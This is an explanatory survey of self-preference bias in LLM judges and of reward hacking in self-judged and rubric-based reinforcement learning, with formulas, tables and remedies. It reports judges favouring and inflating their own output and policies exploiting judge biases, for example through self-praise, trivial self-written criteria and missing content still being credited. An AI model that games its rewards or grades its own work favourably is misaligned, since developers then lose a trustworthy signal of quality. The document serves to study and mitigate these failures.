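A judge that ranks its own stories above another model's may have a self-preference bias, or its stories may be better. Telling which is true requires an outside standard of quality. During training, a judge mostly compares the policy's answers with each other, but the bias is easiest to measure when some of the texts come from other models or people.

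### A model that recognises its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarised the same articles. Each model then saw its own summary of an article beside one by another model or a person, and had to pick the better one or, in a separate test, the one it had written. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary.

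All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when a person wrote the alternative. The researchers had no human ratings of quality, but for any two models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and the two models agree on quality, GPT-3.5 should give its own 0.3. If it gives them 0.6 instead, the two can't both be right about which summaries are better, so either at least one favours its own writing, or they have different standards and each writes to its own.

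GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. Its preferences also depended mostly on the order in which the summaries appeared. When the order changed, Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

To test whether recognising its own writing causes a model to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. This raised their accuracy above 90%. They trained other copies to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, and some to answer "1" every time or at random. Across all these copies, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one dataset also increased both self-recognition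 and self-preference on the other.

The researchers checked whether causation could be reversed, with models recognising their summaries because those summaries were better. Training for recognition hadn't improved the summaries, as judges' average preference for the trained models' new summaries over the old ones was 0.46.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when the question changes, since both tests show two summaries and ask for "1" or "2". Some of the trained models produced only the characters "1" and "2" when asked to write a summary, so the training had clearly affected their responses to other prompts. The control tasks don't rule this explanation out, because they trained the models to pick something other than their own summary. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal hypothesis without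 fully validating it, and that they didn't control for quality.

### Three measures of the same judge

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own lighthouse stories with another model's and picks its own 70 times. The raw difference between the two models' shares of wins is 70% minus 30%, or 40 percentage points. Careful readers then compare the same stories. The table shows two possible results.

| | Readers prefer the judge's story in 60 pairs | Readers prefer it in 70 pairs |
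|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own story | 70 | 70 |
| ...when readers do too | 54 of 60 | 63 of 70 |
| ...when readers prefer the other | 16 of 40 | 7 of 30 |
| Raw difference | 40 points | 40 points |
| Difference in agreement with readers | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13 |
| DBG score | 10 points | 0 points |

The second measure comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They ask whether the judge agrees with people more often when its own text deserves to win:

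$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

The DBG score, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, is the judge's rate of choosing its own text minus the rate at which a trusted "gold" judge chooses it. If δ is the true quality gap between two answers and b is the judge's bias, both on the scale of the logistic function σ, then

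$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

The same bias b produces a smaller DBG score when the contest is one-sided. A b of 0.44 raises a 60% win rate to 70%, but raises a 95.3% win rate only to 96.9%. DBG scores are therefore hard to compare between a judge that usually wins and one in a close contest.

Chen and colleagues used the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judgment. On 100 pairs that people also compared, one model got 66% of the wins in the gold verdicts and 63% in the human verdicts, although the two sets of verdicts agreed on only 74 pairs.

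How often a judge picks its own answers can be misleading without gold judgments for comparison. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, which was less often than the gold judges chose them (54.5%). Llama chose its own answers 50% of the time, but the gold judges chose them only 45.5% of the time, so its DBG score is 4.5 points.

Differences this small are close to the limit of what the 500 prompts used here can detect. If a judge and the gold judgment disagree on a quarter of pairs, the standard error of the DBG score is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 points. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,500 prompts.

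### How ordinary errors can look like bias

In the right-hand column of the table, the judge has a DBG score of zero but scores 0.13 on the measure based on agreement with people. The judge made seven errors in each direction, which is 10% of the 70 stories that deserved to win and 23% of the 30 that didn't. Any judge that picks its own text as often as people do, but makes some errors, will get a positive score on this measure if its text usually wins and a negative score if its text usually loses.

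This affects the best-known result from Wataoka and colleagues. They measured eight models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two answers. GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.520. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%) but with only 118 of the 278 votes against them (42.4%). GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9% of these pairs and people chose it in 87.6%, a difference of 2.3 points on the DBG measure.

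A judge can get a high score even without favouring its own answers. Suppose a model's answers really are better in 90% of pairs, and the judge and the voters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each then chooses the model's answers 82% of the time. The judge agrees with 89% of the votes for the model and 50% of the votes against it, and the difference is a bias of 0.39. Much of GPT-4's score could have arisen this way, because each pair had a single vote and some of the votes against GPT-4 were probably mistakes.

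A high DBG score can also result from random judging. Chen and colleagues report that smaller models are much more biased. When each model judged its own answers against those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. But a judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points. The smallest model may therefore be unable to judge rather than biased towards its own answers.

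Random errors can only pull a win rate towards 50%, so a builder can quickly check whether they could explain a gap between a model's judgments and the gold judges'. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, gave itself a win rate of 53.8%, while the gold judges gave it 49.0%. Because this gap crosses 50%, it is better evidence of bias than the 0.5B model's much larger gap, though it is only about two standard errors.

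*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg and colleagues, makes a stronger version of the sceptics' case, attributing almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on questions that are hard to assess. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, which tests self-preference without any generated prose. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, 30 times, from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. All ten then scored the 300 sets out of seven, without being told who had chosen them. Although the wording was the same for every model, the choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model for 50.7% of the sets, compared with 10% by chance.

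Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly. The researchers separated the two effects with a regression:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{chooser}} + u_{\text{set}}$$

The u terms account for strict or lenient judges, for models that choose well or badly, and for repeated scoring of the same set. The coefficient β_S is the bonus that remains when the judge and chooser are the same model. It was 0.181 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. A second analysis, which kept all ten judges and let the bonus vary between them, also found no significant self-preference on average.

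The bonus varied around that average by about half a point between judges, so some judges may favour themselves while others do the opposite. The experiment also removed the wording, which is where a model would most easily recognise its own work. It's good evidence against inferring bias from raw score gaps, but weaker evidence that a judge would be neutral about its own stories.

### Answers of equal quality

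Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers out of ten, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. A win counted only if the model chose its own answer in both presentation orders.

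Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline taken from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. One answer in each pair serves as the target:

$$\beta = P(\text{picks own, both orders}) - P(\text{picks target, both orders})$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, had the strongest bias toward its own answers. It chose them in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, for a β of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. It chose them in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, for a β of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

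Each model also judged 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, to screen out judges that were guessing. Seven of the 20 models got fewer than 80 right, including DeepSeek-R1 with 55. Six of the 13 that passed still favoured their own writing, so being good at spotting the better answer didn't make a judge neutral. LongCat had the highest score, at 87.

The baseline corrects for indecision and position bias, but not for general preferences for a style or length, which Yang and colleagues say it removes. Either answer in an outside pair can be the target, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If LongCat prefers neat headings and also writes them, its answers will win because of their headings, and β will be positive even if LongCat can't tell who wrote them. Checking for this would require a second judge to compare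 the same pairs.

The equal-quality standard is also rough. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the permitted gap. Three experts who grouped especially close answers by quality agreed with the automatic classification in 79.8% of pairs. That's respectable for close cases, but in some pairs one answer was still better.

### Rubrics that a program can check

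A rubric seems to leave less room for favouritism, particularly when each criterion is a matter of fact. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 judges and two sets of tasks that programs can check. In IFEval, a criterion might be that an answer contains no commas. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a hidden test, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass it.

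The measure looks only at criteria that an answer actually fails. Let O(J, G) be the share of model G's failures that judge J wrongly marks as passes. The bias is a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio doesn't penalise a lenient judge as long as it is equally lenient to all models, including itself.

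On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most ratios were significant and some were very large, such as GPT-5's at 20.15. The ratio doesn't measure how common the errors are, since error rates of 2% and 0.1% give the same ratio as 60% and 3%. GPT-5 judged 97% of criteria correctly overall, and its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own code.

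A high ratio could also arise because a strong model's bugs are subtler and would fool any judge. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly, and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 among the hardest programs and 7 among easier ones, so difficulty explains only part of its ratio. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest group, with a confidence interval that includes 1.

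Measuring difficulty by how the average judge performs may miss the more important explanation. If GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes a program for the wrong task, it may misread the problem again as judge and approve the program. That would be a shared mistake rather than self-preference. The results for related models fit this explanation. gpt-oss-120b was even more lenient toward GPT-5's failures, with a ratio of 8.95, than toward its own. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because disguising the author wouldn't correct a misreading.

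For subjective criteria, the researchers used HealthBench and treated the majority vote of five models as the correct answer. That standard is unreliable, since strong judges scored only 0.61 to 0.68 out of 1 on the benchmark's own test of judging. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to its treatment of other models, and the smallest Gemma model raised its own by 10.9. Five of the 12 judges lowered their own scores. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, or 1.38 when it was compared only with models of similar quality.

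Judges were more lenient toward their own writing on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. They were also more lenient on negative criteria, which describe a fault to avoid, as K2's published rules against flattery and self-justification do. On IFEval, pairwise comparison produced considerably more bias than marking individual criteria or giving one overall score, perhaps because it sets the judge's own text directly against another model's.

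### Familiarity, style and training data

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it, just because the wording is what it would have expected. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the prompt and the preceding tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since it chose words that it considered likely.

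Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human votes. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At similar perplexity, most judges favoured their own answers no more than other models' answers. If this explanation is right, self-preference is one case of a wider preference for predictable text. However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they didn't test the explanation on the model with the largest bias. They also didn't alter a text's perplexity while keeping its quality fixed, which would give stronger evidence that low perplexity causes the preference.

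Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity wasn't enough to explain their results. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. On HealthBench it was only 1.03, so familiarity may account for more of the bias in conversation than in code. Recognition predicted the bias better. When nine open models were asked whether each output was their own, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88 for outputs they identified as their own and 0.72 for the rest. This supports the account of Panickssery and colleagues, but it is only a correlation, since a program that looks typical of a model may be both easier for it to recognise and more likely to contain its typical misreading.

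Style is a more practical target because a developer can change it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Part of the fall could come from a change in answer quality instead. If the stronger model's rewriting also improved the weaker answers, the true win rates would move towards 50%, and a judge that often guesses would appear less biased.

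Shared training data gives models similar habits, and its effect on measured self-preference depends on which models are compared. Chen and colleagues report that training two different models on the same data reduced the self-preference of both, presumably because their answers became more alike. Pombal and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that a judge may also favor models trained on text it generated. A developer who tests a judge against a closely related model could therefore find no bias and wrongly conclude that the judge is neutral.

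### The effect of an authorship label

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed the judges a label giving the source of each set of story ingredients, and half the time the label was false. The label identified the set only as the judge's own or another language model's. The researchers paired 40 of each judge's own sets with 40 sets by other models that the judge had scored almost the same when it didn't know the source.

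| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Judges scored sets 0.43 points out of seven higher under the "own" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges showed this preference. Compared with their scores without labels, six gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for sets labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the others.

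The real source made no difference, but the researchers had matched the sets on the scores the judge gave without labels, so little difference could remain. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a label, but it can't show that judges are neutral without one.

Labels had a smaller effect on full-length text. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, another model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the judges scored them out of ten. The "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall score and 0.24 to novelty, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A label seems to shift the judge's expectations of the text, and not always favorably.

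In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels on pairs of summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own, but the swap had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. When labels name real models, the models' reputations complicate the results. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment in which three commercial judges gave higher scores to texts labelled as Claude's and lower scores to those labelled as Gemini's.

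### What the remedies achieved

Withholding authorship is the cheapest precaution, since it costs no computation and removes no information about quality. The other remedies have costs.

| Remedy | Change in measured bias | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five judges from different families (Pombal and colleagues) | GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29; no significant change for any member on IFEval | The same or higher on IFEval | Five verdicts instead of one |
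| Separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity (Yang and colleagues) | Down 31.5% on average in four biased judges | Reported as comparable on clear-cut pairs | Longer verdicts |
| Rewriting both answers in one style (Chen and colleagues) | DBG score down from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and from 3.3 to 1.4 | No accuracy figure alongside these scores | One rewrite per answer, and the original style |
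| More reasoning before the verdict (Pombal and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on IFEval rose from 0.98 to 1.63 | Up from 84% to 92% | More computation per verdict |

The committee has the best evidence behind it, but lowering the ratio doesn't always make judging fairer. Judging alone on LiveCodeBench, Gemma 3 27B was nearly neutral, with a ratio of 1.03. The committee's ratio for Gemma's code was 0.41, meaning it wrongly passed Gemma's failures far less often than those of unrelated models. The members also shared some mistakes, which voting can't remove. On tests that every model's code had failed, the five judges agreed more often than chance about which to pass. Pombal and colleagues credit the committee's success mainly to including accurate judges, but their supporting regression predicts each member's bias, not the committee's, so it doesn't test this explanation.

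LongCat also skews the average for separate choices. Its bias fell by 69.9%, which means the average reduction for the other three judges was at most 19%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a single overall verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Claude's ratio rose with more reasoning, but this is only a limited concern because the judge also became more accurate overall and the confidence intervals overlap. The rise still shows that a developer can't rely on a more accurate judge to be more impartial.

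Pombal and colleagues reduced the bias further by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. This mostly reduces coverage on IFEval, but for a lighthouse story the disputed criteria would probably be the ones about voice, imagery and tone. Without them, the rubric would reward little more than following the brief. Panickssery and colleagues suggested disguising authorship, and *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) takes up the idea. Rewriting factual answers in a uniform style removes little that matters, but style is much of what a judge should assess in a story. For stories, a vote among unrelated judges, checked against human readers, is therefore safer.

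## Watching for errors that the loop reinforces

A self-critique reward is needed because most runs can use a panel of unrelated judges, or human readers, on only a small sample of answers. The other rewards come from the model's own verdicts, and the policy learns from wrong verdicts as readily as from right ones.

### What a judge can favour when it wrote every answer

In a self-critique run, the judge compares only the policy's own answers, so it can't favour itself over another author. Suppose the judge's score for a story y is

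$$s(y) = q(y) + b + \lambda\, \ell(y)$$

Here q(y) is the story's quality, b is a bonus for the judge's own writing, ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the story, and λ is how strongly the judge favors familiar text. All four lighthouse stories get the same b, so it cancels when the judge ranks them. The last term differs from story to story, so if λ is positive, the policy's most typical story gets an advantage.

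This would add to the self-critique reward something like the confidence rewards that led to collapse in the experiments by He and colleagues. The stories would grow more alike, and the judge would have no story by another author that included what they lacked. This is an inference, because Wataoka and colleagues found a preference for predictable text when judges compared answers from different models, and the preference may not hold among one model's answers. A developer can test for it by collecting pairs of the policy's stories that readers rate as equally good and counting how often the judge picks the one with the higher ℓ.

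Training doesn't directly reward errors that both the policy and the judge miss, but it doesn't remove them either. If the judge doesn't notice that the keeper rereads a letter he has already burned, the contradiction doesn't lower the story's reward. Such errors become more common when stories that contain them win for other reasons.

### Random errors slow the training

Suppose stories A, B, C and D are in true order of quality, and each story's reward is its win rate over the six comparisons. If the judge picks the better of two stories with probability p, the expected reward of story i is

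$$\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2p - 1)\left(r_i^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where r*_i is the reward from a perfect judge. All differences between expected rewards shrink by the factor 2p − 1. The table compares a perfect judge with one that is right 75% of the time, and with a biased judge described below.

| Expected reward | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge always right | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
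| Judge right 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Judge decides by style in 30% of comparisons, and only D has the style | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

At p = 0.75 the differences are halved, but the order stays the same. If the errors are independent, A's win rate in a single group has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/3), or 0.25, which is as large as its expected lead over the group average. Over 100 similar groups, the standard deviation of A's average win rate falls to 0.025, while the expected lead remains 0.25. Random errors therefore waste computation but don't consistently push the policy in a wrong direction.

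A developer can reduce these errors by taking several votes on each comparison and using the majority. If a single vote is right 75% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 84% of the time. This raises the factor from 0.50 to 0.69 but takes three times as much compute. Votes from one model are rarely independent, so the real gain is smaller.

### A consistent bias changes what the policy learns

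Now suppose the judge is otherwise perfect, but in 30% of comparisons it prefers a story with a solemn ending to one without. If both stories have such an ending, or neither does, it picks the better one. In the last row of the table, only D ends solemnly. D is the worst of the four stories, but on average it now earns more than C.

Suppose that, over many prompts, solemn endings are equally common in good and bad stories, and a share f of the policy's stories have one. The expected reward is then 0.5 + 0.15(1 − f) for a story with a solemn ending and 0.5 − 0.15f for a story without. The difference is 0.15 whatever the value of f, so training keeps favoring solemn endings as they become more common. Under K2's objective with τ = 1, a round of training that fully reached its target would multiply the odds of a solemn ending by about e^0.15, or 1.16. If a quarter of stories had solemn endings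 at the start, 60% would have them after ten such rounds and 87% after twenty. Real updates move in the same direction but only part of the way to the target.

Once every story ends solemnly, the ending no longer affects any comparison. The average win rate is one half, as it was at the start, so the reward log doesn't show the change.

The biased judge also scores higher in tests than the noisy one. It picks the better story 85% of the time when only one of the two has a solemn ending, and every time otherwise. A developer who chose judges by accuracy would prefer it to the noisy judge, which is right 75% of the time, even though the biased judge does more lasting damage. Checkable prompts may never expose the bias, because solutions to the odd-numbers problem don't have solemn endings.

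### When a model's own grades rise

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested self-assigned rewards with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. When the models' own grades set their rewards, the grades rose substantially but accuracy did not rise to match. Grades were especially inflated in summarization, where quality is more ambiguous. When the grades no longer affected the reward, inflation fell, though the models could still be overconfident. Ranking answers against each other prevents this inflation of absolute grades but does not reduce the style bias.

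A model's scores for its own work can diverge from human scores even when no weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both edit and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. Human annotators used the same rubric, and each saw only one draft of an essay. The judge and the annotators scored the original essays similarly, but the judge scored the edited ones much higher. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation; the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or dropped. GPT-4 also gave its own edits inflated scores, but the human scores for its later drafts were rising.

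Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, report the most encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, whose rubrics averaged about 11 criteria. The current policy checked each of its answers against every criterion, and GRPO used the weighted total as the reward. GPT-4.1 then graded the trained models on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations.

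| Model | Score from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy of Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, less random verdicts | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as judge, more random verdicts | 0.500 |

In effect, this experiment compares a live judge with a copy frozen at the start, and the live judge did better. The paper gives one score for each setting, so chance could account for part of the four- or five-point difference. The judge's agreement with physicians didn't fall during training, even though nobody trained it to judge. Self-grading also halved the number of GPUs and shortened each training step by 25% to 35%.

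The medical rubrics probably contributed to this success. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, so the model decided whether an answer met a criterion, but not what counted as good. K2's judge has much more freedom when it applies a few general rules to a story. The model's own grades were an unreliable measure of progress. For the same answers from the untrained model, Qwen3-32B gave an average score of 0.288, Kimi K2 gave 0.250 and GPT-4.1 gave 0.147.

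The trained model's answers became more complete but longer and less clear. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture that added examples graded by GPT-4.1, training crashed after about 600 steps because the model began repeating itself. They had GPT-4.1 grade the final answers with the same kind of rubric used in training, and didn't have people compare them.

### Why a high rubric score may not mean a better answer

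Experiments with separate judges show what those rubric scores could be hiding. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met since the last check, and measured how many of them the whole panel rejected:

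$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\, N J}{\sum w\, N}$$

The rate is the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop. But on HealthBench, the medical policy trained with that judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

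Training with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, still left problems. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy to the untrained model, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubric's points but became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These results from Mahmoud and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the 0.500 on HealthBench measures overall quality. They also show that an outside judge that checks only the rubric can miss flaws the rubric doesn't cover.

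Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges still credit an answer for meeting a criterion after the relevant content is removed. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that the training judge had approved, deleting the content that met a particular criterion and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still approved 82.0% of the edited answers on that criterion, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic statements, they approved 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. A developer can run the same test on a self-judge before training. For the lighthouse story, the developer would delete the passage in which the keeper opens the letter and ask the judge whether the story still follows the brief.

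Even one undeserved award can push an update in the wrong direction. If four answers receive rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the first is 0.1 above average, so training makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its reward was for something the answer doesn't contain, its correct reward is 0.4, which is 0.05 below the new average, and training should have made it less likely.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

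In most runs, nobody knows the judge's biases beforehand. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a specific format. The researchers could then track the ordinary score separately.

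In six of eight runs with Qwen3-4B, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier if the feature was more common in good answers during the first 60 steps, because training on quality then spread the feature too. On instruction-following prompts, the favoured words appeared at step 116 but self-praise didn't appear until step 478, so a run can look healthy for 400 steps and still be about to go wrong. Once a habit appeared, it usually spread quickly over the next 100 steps.

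The policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7% on a strict instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the planted bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that grades Arena-Hard favored the same habits.

### Criteria that the model writes for itself

A model that writes its own rubric has another way to raise its reward. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy first writes criteria for a request and then an answer. A separate judge checks the answer against those criteria and against reference criteria from a dataset. The policy could earn an easy reward by writing trivial criteria, such as "the story has an ending". To discourage this, the researchers add a format reward that depends on the number of criteria n:

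$$R_{\mathrm{format}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n - 10|}{5}\right)$$

The reward is highest for ten criteria and zero for five or fewer, or fifteen or more. But it depends only on the number of criteria, so ten trivial ones would receive the full reward.

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Instruction following | Judging with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Plus reward from reference criteria | 56.81 | 74.55 |
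| Plus reward from its own criteria | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Plus both rewards | 57.88 | 73.63 |

For the last column, another model used the rubrics to judge answers in RewardBench 2. Rewarding the policy for meeting its own criteria improved its answers but made its rubrics worse for judging. A developer who monitored only the answers would have missed this decline. The decline matters in a self-critique run because the same rubrics would supply the next rewards.

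Yu and colleagues suggest that self-written criteria help by making the policy follow its own plan more consistently, but their measurements give this little support. On IFEval, the policy's answers met its own criteria 69.0% of the time when meeting them was rewarded, and 68.7% when only the reference criteria were rewarded. The practical lesson is to keep some criteria that the policy can't rewrite, and to test regularly whether its own criteria help a judge choose the better answer.

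### Criteria that every answer passes

A criterion that every answer passes, or every answer fails, adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out of the advantage. In *RuACT* (2026), when Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions with eight answers each, all eight passed 35.69% of the criteria and all eight failed 25.19%. Only the remaining 39% of criteria distinguished between the answers.

If every story passes the criterion "keeps to the brief", the policy may have mastered the skill, the criterion may be too coarse, or the judge may be approving everything. In *RuACT*, an independent judge found differences in quality among the answers for 71% of the criteria that every answer passed. The researchers therefore split each such criterion into narrower ones, keep those that only some of the current answers pass, and divide the original criterion's weight between it and the ones they keep.

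On new answers, the share of pairs with different rewards rose from 65.9% to 88.9%. Agreement between the reward ranking and an independent judge's ranking rose from 57.7% to 60.8%, where tying every pair would give 50%. When the researchers used shuffled narrower criteria instead, 90.4% of pairs had different rewards, but agreement fell to 53.6%. Giving more pairs different rewards is therefore useful only if the better answers get the higher rewards. A self-judge that guessed on the narrower criteria would also give more pairs different rewards, so an unrelated judge should confirm those criteria before they affect the reward.

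*RuACT* describes a different remedy for criteria that every answer fails. In a test on 100 cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%, so the model could usually meet the criterion but rarely did so unprompted. Training then teaches the model to imitate its prompted behaviour when the criterion is not in the prompt. With both remedies, the average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks was 59.1%, compared with 56.5% for GRPO.

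### Whether the judge should read the policy's reasoning

Many policies write out their reasoning before the final answer, and the developer has to decide whether the judge reads it. In the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier drafts and comments the writer and the judge could see. The judge's scores diverged clearly from human scores when it and the writer saw the same history. When one saw more than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. A copy of the same model that judged each essay without any history also stayed close to the human scores. So sharing weights didn't cause the inflation by itself, and giving the judge a fresh context is a simple precaution.

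*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also limits what the judge sees, in tasks that combine images and text. The judge reads the answer but not the image, because a judge that saw the image might work out a fact itself and wrongly credit the policy with stating it. Where a program can check a criterion, a model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value. In the paper's audits, these precautions reduced wrongly awarded credit.

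Neither experiment tested a judge that reads the policy's private reasoning, but both suggest hiding that reasoning from the judge on open-ended prompts. If the plan calls for a subtle ending, the judge could see one in the story even if it isn't there. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 34.6% of the wrongly credited criteria involved a judge treating something absent or merely implied as if the answer had stated it. Showing the judge the plan would probably make this error more common, and it would also give the judge information that the user, who reads only the story, doesn't have.

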